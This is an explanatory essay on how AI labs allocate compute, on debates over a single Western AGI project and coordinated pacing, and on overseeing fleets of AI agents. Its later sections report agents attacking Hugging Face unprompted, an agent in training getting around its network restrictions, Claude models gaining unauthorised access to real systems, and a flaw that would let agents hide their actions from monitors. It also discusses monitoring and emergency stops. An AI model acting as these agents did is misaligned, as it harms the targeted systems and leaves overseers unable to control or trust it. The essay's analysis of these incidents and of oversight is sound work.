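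The merger explains only part of this. When models were smaller, a researcher could do a meaningful project with modest compute, and the market at Brain suited many small, independent projects. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, Google put its resources into much larger models. Once one run could take a large part of the company's chips, Weitzman's reasoning would favour more central planning even if the two labs had stayed apart.

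Several researchers have left Google, at least partly over compute. Dai wanted to build AI that understands images better, concluded that Google wouldn't give him enough chips for it, and founded a start-up, Elorian. Anna Goldie said Google offered her more compute to stay, but she left anyway and launched Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 with another DeepMind researcher, Azalia Mirhoseini. Ricursive has raised $335 million, and Goldie says it has about as much compute as Google had offered her. Ioannis Antonoglou, who left in 2024, thought Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training.

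In the most expensive case, Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring Noam Shazeer back from his own company. According to Hindustan Times, less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

Google told Bloomberg it has a rigorous, ongoing process for giving compute to its most important priorities, balancing the needs of current customers and users against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build the most advanced models, because the rest of the company depends on those models. He acknowledged that compute is short for now. Google's researchers compete for compute with its search business and paying cloud customers, who had signed contracts worth more than $460 billion that Google had yet to book as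 revenue.

The departures show that researchers were unhappy, not that Google allocated its compute wrongly. When teams want more chips than there are, even a perfect allocator has to refuse good projects, and some of the people it refuses will leave. Most of those who spoke to Bloomberg by name now work at start-ups that compete with large companies for staff, so they have a reason to stress the freedom they gained. Showing that Google chose badly would require comparing what the refused projects could have achieved with what Google got from the chips instead, so even a great success at Elorian wouldn't be enough.

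Still, an allocation can drive people away, a drawback that is easy to overlook when comparing projects. Google's offer to Goldie also suggests that researchers can get more compute by threatening to leave, which rewards good outside offers more than good experiments.

The complaint about long-term research also comes from someone whose lab benefits from the current priorities, which makes it harder to dismiss as the view of people who lost out. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, has expressed frustration that long-term research gets too little compute, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. The complaint is also what one would expect if researchers choose questions they think the allocator will favor.

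### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI tried to protect one kind of long-term research with a public promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a new team, led by senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

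This pledge left a lot open. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so if its compute grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of the new total. The pledge also had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never specified whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Some of the compute may also have been meant for other teams, since OpenAI called the new team its main research bet on the problem but expected many others to contribute.

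OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Leike had just resigned, and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn anonymously that it had never received close to 20%. It got its compute through the company's normal budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

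Five of them said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. Sutskever didn't go back to work after the dispute, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. If so, the team needed a powerful ally to get compute the company had already publicly promised. A quota that specified a number of chips and a date for each quarter would have depended less on him.

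When OpenAI disbanded the team, it moved the members into the wider research organisation, where they might have found it easier to share other groups' chips, so the change didn't necessarily mean less safety research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a case for the move but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

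That summer Senator Brian Schatz (2024) and four other senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. The company said it would continue to do so, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

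Altman presented this as what the company had said the previous July, but his version is easier to satisfy in that it covers safety across the whole company. The 2023 announcement was about controlling AI much smarter than humans, and it described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. Under Altman's version, those efforts can count too. OpenAI could arguably also include the monitoring it added in August 2026, although monitoring existing agents isn't the long-term research it originally described.

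A fixed reservation matters most to a company's low-priority work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that the company's top two priorities are a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it won't have enough compute for even those two. If OpenAI followed such a ranking strictly, everything below second place would get nothing. The four years in the original pledge end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet its literal terms by providing most of the compute near the end.

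## The dispute over a single AI project

Google and OpenAI each divide their chips among their own teams. Some proposals go much further and would put most of the US and allied compute for developing the most advanced AI under one project. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Researchers call the most advanced models and the work of building them "the frontier".

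No such project exists, so much of the dispute is about hypothetical scenarios. Some of the claims can be checked against how AI companies behave now, or against the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

### How one project could absorb the others

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. The partnership is a fuller version of the "megaproject" in the paper Belfield co-wrote with Sastry, Heim and colleagues.

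Belfield's argument starts from cost. In 2024 a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, and he expected this to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. Building the chip cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run. He thinks only a giant technology company, a government or a group of allies could afford those prices. European countries shared the cost of CERN's particle accelerators for a similar reason, but Belfield prefers to compare the project to the F-35 fighter programme, because AI has military uses and the United States led that programme while allies helped pay for it. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

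The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, because other customers have already ordered the current one.
2. The partnership trains one frontier model and gives its members access.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a larger cluster with each new generation of chips. They decide whether to continue every one or two years.
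4. The partnership absorbs the remaining private and national projects.
5. It makes agreements with adversaries, chiefly China, about monitoring. They would not become members.

Control becomes central in the fourth phase. Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership for a specified period. Selling to it first would give it a priority rating, and selling only to it would set everyone else's quota at zero. Private companies would not be banned from training frontier models, but a company outside the partnership would always be a generation behind. It could train smaller models or build on the partnership's. The partnership would eventually release all its old chips to the market as it moved on to newer ones, but it would keep its power because it would get the newer ones first.

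US law may already let the government confine frontier AI training to a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and services needed for defence and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could monopolise the necessary compute and so in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. She adds that lawyers could contest this, especially if Congress or the courts had not approved it. Belfield describes the act more narrowly, as a way to make companies fill government orders ahead of their other orders.

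Belfield ranks allied, private and purely national AI projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he notes that the field has no consensus. Several of the high rankings depend on allies having real influence, although he expects the US government to make the decisions and only notify or consult the others. An unhappy ally could withdraw, which is a serious threat from the Netherlands or Taiwan because their companies are essential to making the chips, but Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence.

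### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a single project is likely or desirable. She asks what would make one safer if the US government created it, and recommends seven features:

- Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. They also have an emergency channel and a protected way to dissent.
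- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run immediately. A longer pause needs approval from increasingly senior people.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves larger training runs and new uses of a model. At each checkpoint the staff must show that it is safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board must agree.
- One team audits the safety work while another estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
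- A separate office tracks China's progress and plans for crises, including theft of a model and an attempted coup by insiders.
- A national laboratory develops ways to verify that countries are keeping to any international limits on AI.
- The staff write a plan, which the board must approve, for using AI to do the project's own research. It includes a hard limit on how much AI may speed that research up, since a thirtyfold speed-up could require thirty times as many hours of human oversight.

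Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews, where the researcher can depart from the prepared questions, with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't report how many people she interviewed, who they were or what she asked, so the interviews are weak evidence that experts in general would support this list.

Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents are more useful. Workers on a Toyota production line can stop it if they suspect a fault, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has panels that review safety objections from staff. But a badly fitted car door is easier to recognise than a model that hides its abilities during a test. She acknowledges that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, and that following her rules would therefore delay AGI. A government that had set up the project to reach AGI first might not accept the delay.

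### Racing between Western developers

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares one project with several. The simplest argument for one is that it would have no Western competitor, whereas competing companies have a reason to hurry and may neglect safety.

There is evidence for the first half of this. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Anthropic's chief executive also conceded in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, which makes AI's risks more acute.

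Forethought replies that teams inside one project could still race each other, and that regulation could restrain separate companies. It adds that competition can also reward safety, because companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Amodei gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so.

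That is one executive's account of his own company's influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks this is a poor bargain because Anthropic also induces its rivals to build more capable AI. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei agrees that being in front speeds up the field.

Readers who commented on Forethought's note thought it had missed a stronger argument for one project. Every additional developer is another chance for somebody to build a catastrophic system. If each of n projects independently has a probability p of doing so, the probability that at least one does is

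1 − (1 − p)^n

With a p of 5%, one project gives a 5% risk and four give about 18.5%.

But the projects probably aren't independent. If they all use similar training methods, they are likely to fail or succeed together, and the total risk is closer to 5%. A merged project might also train as many dangerous models as four companies would have. Merging helps only if it reduces the number of risky attempts or makes each one safer, so its benefit depends heavily on how careful the project's leaders are.

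### A larger lead over China

A merged project could pool the participants' chips and might therefore reach AGI sooner. If it were far enough ahead of China, it could slow down and test its systems at the most dangerous stage.

Suppose separate American companies would take 24 months to reach some dangerous level of capability and China would take 30, giving the United States a six-month lead. If merging the American efforts into a single project saves four months, the lead grows to ten, and the project can spend the extra time on safety. If China responds by merging its own projects and also saves four months, the lead is six months again. Both countries then reach that level four months earlier, with less time for safety research beforehand.

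Forethought lists other ways the lead could disappear. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a larger lead, a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China could find it politically difficult to pause.

The commenters disagreed about whether merging the projects would speed up American AI. One thought the most important effect would be a massive slowdown, which someone worried about AI might welcome. Another expected merging to bring AGI sooner, and argued for comparing projects at the same level of capability instead of on the same date, because the dangers depend mainly on what the AI can do.

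Pooling chips makes larger training runs possible, but how much faster a merged project would go, and how China would react, are guesses. There is a little evidence about China's reaction. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal to slow down an attempt to curb China's AI development. However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China would probably react no better to an American-led project that excluded it. But Forethought allows that China may be unable to speed up much even if it wants to. US export rules already make the best servers scarce and expensive there.

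A lead also helps only if the people in front know they have one. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress. She would keep the office that tracks China separate from the teams building AI, because those teams could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster.

Belfield hopes that including allies would make the project less alarming to China. An American president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack using AI if other governments and companies had to take part. The argument is plausible, but less so if the allies are only notified.

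### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A single project would have fewer security systems for a thief to break into, more money to spend on them, and closer help from the government.

Belfield reports that in 2024 none of the companies had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the top two are meant to stop determined states. The companies may have improved their security since then.

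This is good evidence that the companies needed help, but not that they needed to merge. A government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. Belfield says the highest levels of security might involve windowless rooms, intrusive vetting and limits on foreign travel. He thinks companies are unlikely to accept such measures unless the government makes their competitors adopt them too, which it could do with a rule for every frontier developer.

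Some commenters weren't convinced that several projects could ever be as secure as one. A thief needs only one copy, so if the companies' models are about equally capable, overall security is only as good as the weakest company's. More companies with the same knowledge also means more people who can leak it.

Forethought expects a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. If the project grew larger than all the separate companies combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought's best guess is that merging the companies' projects would make models harder to steal but give China a stronger reason to try. If so, merging would be more useful for keeping models from criminals and weaker states than from China.

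The Manhattan Project fits this guess. Despite its secrecy, it leaked to the Soviet Union, most importantly through the physicist Klaus Fuchs. It is only one case, though, and several smaller bomb projects might have leaked more.

### Scrutiny, public access and the executive

The main arguments against a single project are about power. When there are several developers, each employs people who understand the technology and have an incentive to expose a rival's misconduct. A merger would leave few such people outside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board, auditors and dissent channel would replace some of this scrutiny, but internal auditors, unlike competitors, need the project's permission to exist. Forethought asks what would stop an extremely powerful project from ignoring its checks.

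The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent here too. Belfield notes that the government hid part of its funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. A panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but its advice wasn't binding. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, many of the project's scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb on Japan. Secrecy is easier to justify in a world war than in peacetime, but a race for AGI could provide a similar justification.

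The public might also get less access to AI. Competing companies have to offer better products to more people at lower prices, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Belfield's partnership would let licensed companies in each member country adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought suggests something similar, but warns that the project could later reverse such a policy. In 2026 the price per token fell even as chip rents rose. Competition probably contributed, although more efficient models would also have lowered prices.

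Finally, a single project would be closer to the president and his officials. Forethought reasons that the executive has limited time, so it can be more deeply involved with one project than with several. The project would gain access to state resources, and both the project and the executive would lose some independence, which makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Some commenters worried that a president would appoint someone incompetent or careless to run the project.

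AI companies can also become close to the state without merging. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about the government acquiring shares or part of their profits. Keeping the companies separate therefore doesn't guarantee their independence from the state, but the state would still have to reach an arrangement with each of them.

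### Forethought's verdict

Forethought concludes that centralising Western AGI development is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but it is very uncertain about this. It is more certain that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

Forethought would change its mind if governments couldn't secure several projects or regulate the race between them, if a single project wouldn't make China speed up much, or if someone designed a single project with checks that hold, though it hadn't seen a convincing design. It is also unclear how to weigh one catastrophe against another, a trade-off Forethought didn't model. Forethought's paper puts the probability of doom from AI that doesn't follow human intentions below 10%, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates. One commenter thought the paper's reasoning depended entirely on that low probability.

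Two people could agree about everything a merger would do and still disagree about whether to have one, because they start with different estimates of the risk of AI takeover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a merger would cut that risk by a third but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 9% without a merger should oppose merging, since it would reduce that risk by only three points. At 45%, the reduction would be fifteen points, so someone with that estimate should support it. If merging doesn't reduce the takeover risk at all, which is closer to Forethought's view, both people should oppose it.

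People who favour a merger sometimes argue that it will happen anyway, partly because training costs are growing, so governments should start early and do it well. Forethought replies that high costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If n companies split revenue equally and each spends C on training, they can all cover that cost as long as total revenue is at least nC, so revenue above 2C leaves room for two projects. Competition law also discourages monopoly.

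Another reason for a single project is that AI which improves itself could give the leading company a decisive advantage. Forethought takes this seriously, but thinks a government could prevent it, for example by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best model. The third reason is national security, to which Forethought replies that a government can be heavily involved through defence contracts and partnerships without merging projects.

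Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects. A single project could train models and test their safety, then hand them to private companies to sell, or it could be an unchecked monopoly run by a few people with influence in government. Several projects could work under rules that prevent disasters or under rules that waste time. The good versions of both arrangements need a competent government, so a country that would regulate companies badly would probably run a single project badly too.

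### The case against government control

In the R Street Institute essay, Adam Thierer rejects government control of AI in any form. He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation, which covers government shareholdings and profit-sharing partnerships. His targets include Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies and the administration's talks.

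Thierer argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work. Companies try different products and methods, and customers abandon the bad ones. If the government were a co-owner, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Hayek objected that a planner lacks knowledge that other people already have, whereas Thierer's objection is that some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until competitors have tried things.

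Belfield accepts part of this. He warns that his own partnership could stifle different approaches and impose a single method of training. Commenters on Forethought's note disagreed about whether this had happened in nuclear fusion research. One claimed that progress became very slow after supporters of a single large reactor design won most of the public money. Another replied that fusion needed better magnets and other materials that didn't exist yet, and that its difficulty may have caused the centralisation. The example is weak evidence for either side because nobody knows what the neglected designs would have achieved.

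Thierer's argument is strongest against officials choosing what AI researchers work on. It is weaker against a government shareholding, since a shareholder can collect profits without choosing a training method, and weaker still against a veto on one dangerous system. Discovery by trial and error also works only if the errors are survivable, and people worried about catastrophic AI deny that they are. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Forethought also hopes that regulation can restrain separate companies, though it expects the rules to be hard to write.

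### Coordinated limits without a merger

In 2026 some leaders of AI companies proposed a middle option, in which the companies stay separate and keep their own compute but agree to limit how fast they advance. Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier" in his September essay. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

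He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it follows its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow. By November, Amodei wrote, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

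The November essay calls for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

This plan includes a veto on developing AI too fast, but no central allocator owns the chips or decides each company's share. The veto would still affect how companies use their compute, since a company that reached its limit on developing new models could move chips to safety research or to serving customers. Forethought considers a stricter version, in which companies need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. Belfield suggests enforcing domestic rules by letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate enough chips for a frontier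 training run.

Pacing could reduce racing without removing the competitors who scrutinise each other. But every company would gain by secretly going faster than the rest, so the plan depends on the evaluators. The second step also faces legal obstacles, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. That support may be hard to get. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

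Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of the race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting every company's speed could help the leading company by making it harder for others to catch up. Amodei's request for legislation partly addresses this objection, although he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time.

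Even the plan's supporters may not mean the same thing by it. Elon Musk endorsed pacing, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do nothing about systems that are dangerous during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. It would also leave the companies with much better AI than everyone else, which is one of critics' fears about a single project.

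## What changes when the shared resource is a fleet of agents

Agents will probably do much of the work of building the most advanced AI, whether one project builds it or several companies do. A chip quota limits how many agents a claimant can run, but the operator of a fleet also has to decide what the agents may access, who checks their work and which model they run on.

### Four things to allocate

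Besides compute, an agent needs permission to use tools and data. For example, an agent that can't open a company's code can't repair it. An agent also needs some of a person's time to approve its riskier actions or check the result, and someone has to choose which model and version it runs on.

An operator can change what agents are allowed to do without changing how much compute a team has. When OpenAI restarted training of its most capable models in October 2026, it withdrew their internet access until it has better safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents can still use browsers and write code, but only on isolated systems with saved web pages, and that only authorised agents may communicate. Under such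 restrictions, a team could keep all its chips and still have to stop a project that depended on the live web.

Waiting for permission can also delay a fleet that has plenty of compute. At the Pentagon, software needs an "authority to operate" before it reaches users. According to the department's chief AI officer, getting one can take up to two years, and a model may be out of date by then (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon is now trying out AI agents on the paperwork.

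The choice of model affects the other three. A larger model uses more compute per token, and an operator may restrict its strongest models most. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such restrictions on Astra, a then unreleased model that OpenAI thought might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. The company required its strictest security for all work with Astra and monitoring for all use of it with tools. A team that chose Astra therefore got tighter permissions, and some of the work had to wait until staff moved it to more secure systems.

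### When reviewers run out before chips

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each run 5 agents. It also has 500 reviewers who each work 6 hours a day, and every agent needs 12 minutes of review a day. (All of these numbers are invented.) The usable fleet is the smaller of

chips × agents per chip = 10,000 × 5 = 50,000

and

review minutes ÷ review minutes per agent = (500 × 360) ÷ 12 = 15,000.

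So the company can use 15,000 agents, which keep only 3,000 of its chips busy. It could use 30 more agents for each reviewer it added, but having more chips would not raise the number.

Suppose a central office gives two teams 5,000 chips each, enough for 25,000 agents apiece. If one team has 400 of the reviewers and the other has 100, they can use only 12,000 and 3,000 agents. Despite equal chip quotas, the assignment of reviewers makes one team's usable fleet four times the size of the other's. Dominant resource fairness could in principle divide chips and review time together. But reviewers, unlike gigabytes of memory, aren't interchangeable, since a person who can check a legal summary may not be able to check a change to a network.

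A model that needs more compute per agent can make the usable fleet larger if its work takes less time to review. Suppose a new model allows only 2 agents per chip but needs only 8 minutes of review per agent. Compute then allows 20,000 agents and review allows 22,500, so the company can use 20,000 agents instead of 15,000. An allocator who looked only at chips would think the fleet was shrinking from 50,000 to 20,000, and might well refuse the upgrade.

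The company could also let software do some of the checking. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute each agent uses, roughly OpenAI's estimate for its own system, the 10,000 chips support about 41,700 agents. That is still far more than the reviewers can handle, so here it makes sense to use some of the chips for monitoring to save review time.

Anthropic relies heavily on software for this. In August it screened every action its agents took on its main internal platform and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions in the month. At 12 minutes each, about 34 people working 6 hours a day could review them. Spending 12 minutes a day on each of the platform's roughly 30,000 agents would take 1,000 reviewers.

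A low blocking rate may mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the software misses some misbehavior. A second system checks some of the records afterwards and flags one or two cases in every 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is much higher than the blocking rate, although the two systems may not count the same kind of event. The company also tracks how much of the agents' activity it monitors and how long the monitoring takes to respond. Those figures matter as much as the blocking rate, because an agent can do a lot of damage before a late alert arrives.

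People still have to settle the doubtful cases, and Anthropic has struggled to keep up with them. The Decoder reported in June that human code review had become a bottleneck there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks. By spring, staff were producing these practice tasks, called environments, faster than the company could vet them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of those in use. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so having enough time for review doesn't guarantee good reviews.

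A central operator can move people as well as chips. In the same period Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

### What the published counts measure

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to figures the company published in September. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff approved AI tools, had more than 100,000 custom agents and 1.7 million users by early July, Edwards reports.

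Anthropic counted agents working at the same moment, whereas the Pentagon counted agents that its platform supports, so the Pentagon's fleet isn't necessarily three times as large. A custom agent is typically a saved set of instructions for a model. It may go unused for months, or many people may run it at once. To divide compute or review time, an allocator needs to know how many agents run at once, for how long, and on which model.

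### Stopping a whole fleet

The main benefit of having one operator is that it can stop every agent at once. If ten operators ran the same agents, each would have to notice the danger and agree to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and it found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

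| | What stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; the research runs varied | The reinforcement learning, and research runs case by case. The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
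| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use, without internet access |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | Outside tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Less than five weeks | Both, with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic, reinforcement learning | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review on 31 August |

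The September pause has ended, although OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That length is consistent with a start on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions. OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

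None of these pauses stopped everything. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while the largest runs stayed on hold. A selective stop does less harm to research than a full one, but the operator has to know which model each agent runs on and what that agent is allowed to do.

Restarting takes longer than stopping because someone has to judge each piece of work separately. It also requires allocating resources again. After the July pause, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, which in effect gave that work a higher priority rating than other research still waiting.

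A stop also has to happen quickly. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the activity. On 20 September the automatic stop failed, and staff shut down the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

OpenAI made repairs during the July pause but missed some weaknesses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded from the September incident that the earlier security improvements were insufficient. OpenAI's own tests support his conclusion. After July the company kept a few network connections for purposes such as logging, and during the second pause its test agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before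 training resumed.

Even a fast stop helps only if someone knows that something is wrong. The Straits Times reports that in October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI let outsiders look and they found a flaw, which is a good argument for not leaving the inspection of a fleet to its operator.

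### One fault in every agent

The main drawback of a single fleet is that one mistake can reach every agent. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents. If each has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, about 100 will have one, and the number will rarely be far from that. If they all run on one model that has a 1% chance of the same fault, the average is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that no agent has the fault and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. Correlated demand causes the same problem for a pool of chips, but in a fleet the result could be 10,000 agents doing damage instead of a long queue.

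The fault can be in the model, its instructions or its permissions, and the three Claude incidents involved all of these. The models had internet access they shouldn't have had, because an outside tester's environment was connected by mistake. Their instructions also wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access.

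The models' fault was a tendency to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic says its checks before release did not show how severe the problem was. Every agent that ran on those models could have had the same tendency, whichever team was using it. Cybersecurity tests also repeat the same setup many thousands of times, so a mistake in the setup has many chances to cause harm.

Having one fleet does make repairs easier. Once the operator finds a shared fault, it can fix every agent by correcting one model or withdrawing one permission, whereas a fault that varied from agent to agent would need many repairs. Inspectors can also find a shared fault by examining a few agents, provided it shows up often. A fault that appears only in rare conditions could pass thousands of checks and then appear across the fleet when those conditions arise.

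An operator can limit the damage by trying a new model on a small part of the fleet first, or by dividing the fleet between two models. If each model has an independent 1% chance of a fault, using two lowers the chance that the whole fleet is faulty from 1% to 0.01%. But it raises the chance that at least half the fleet is faulty from 1% to almost 2%, and reviewers have to understand two models instead of one. Two models from the same company probably share training data and methods, so their faults won't be fully independent. Narrow permissions limit the damage however the model behaves. OpenAI has been removing shared services from its research systems and designing network controls so that one compromised run can't by itself give access to the rest.

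### Staff who can refuse or leave

If a manager gives 10,000 employees a bad order, some will question it, some will quietly ignore it and a few may resign. Employees have different experience and worries, so they don't all make the same mistake, but copies of one model with the same instructions are much more likely to do so.

Employees can also raise their objections outside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a public post. An agent can't resign, so an operator doesn't have to offer it more compute, as Google did to keep Goldie, but also loses one sign that it is allocating compute badly.

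Agents can refuse some tasks because developers train them to. But the operator chooses the model and which safeguards to leave on. Anthropic ran the Claude models in the July incidents without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure what the models could do. An operator cannot remove an employee's ability to refuse as easily, and that difference has political consequences when the operator is a government.

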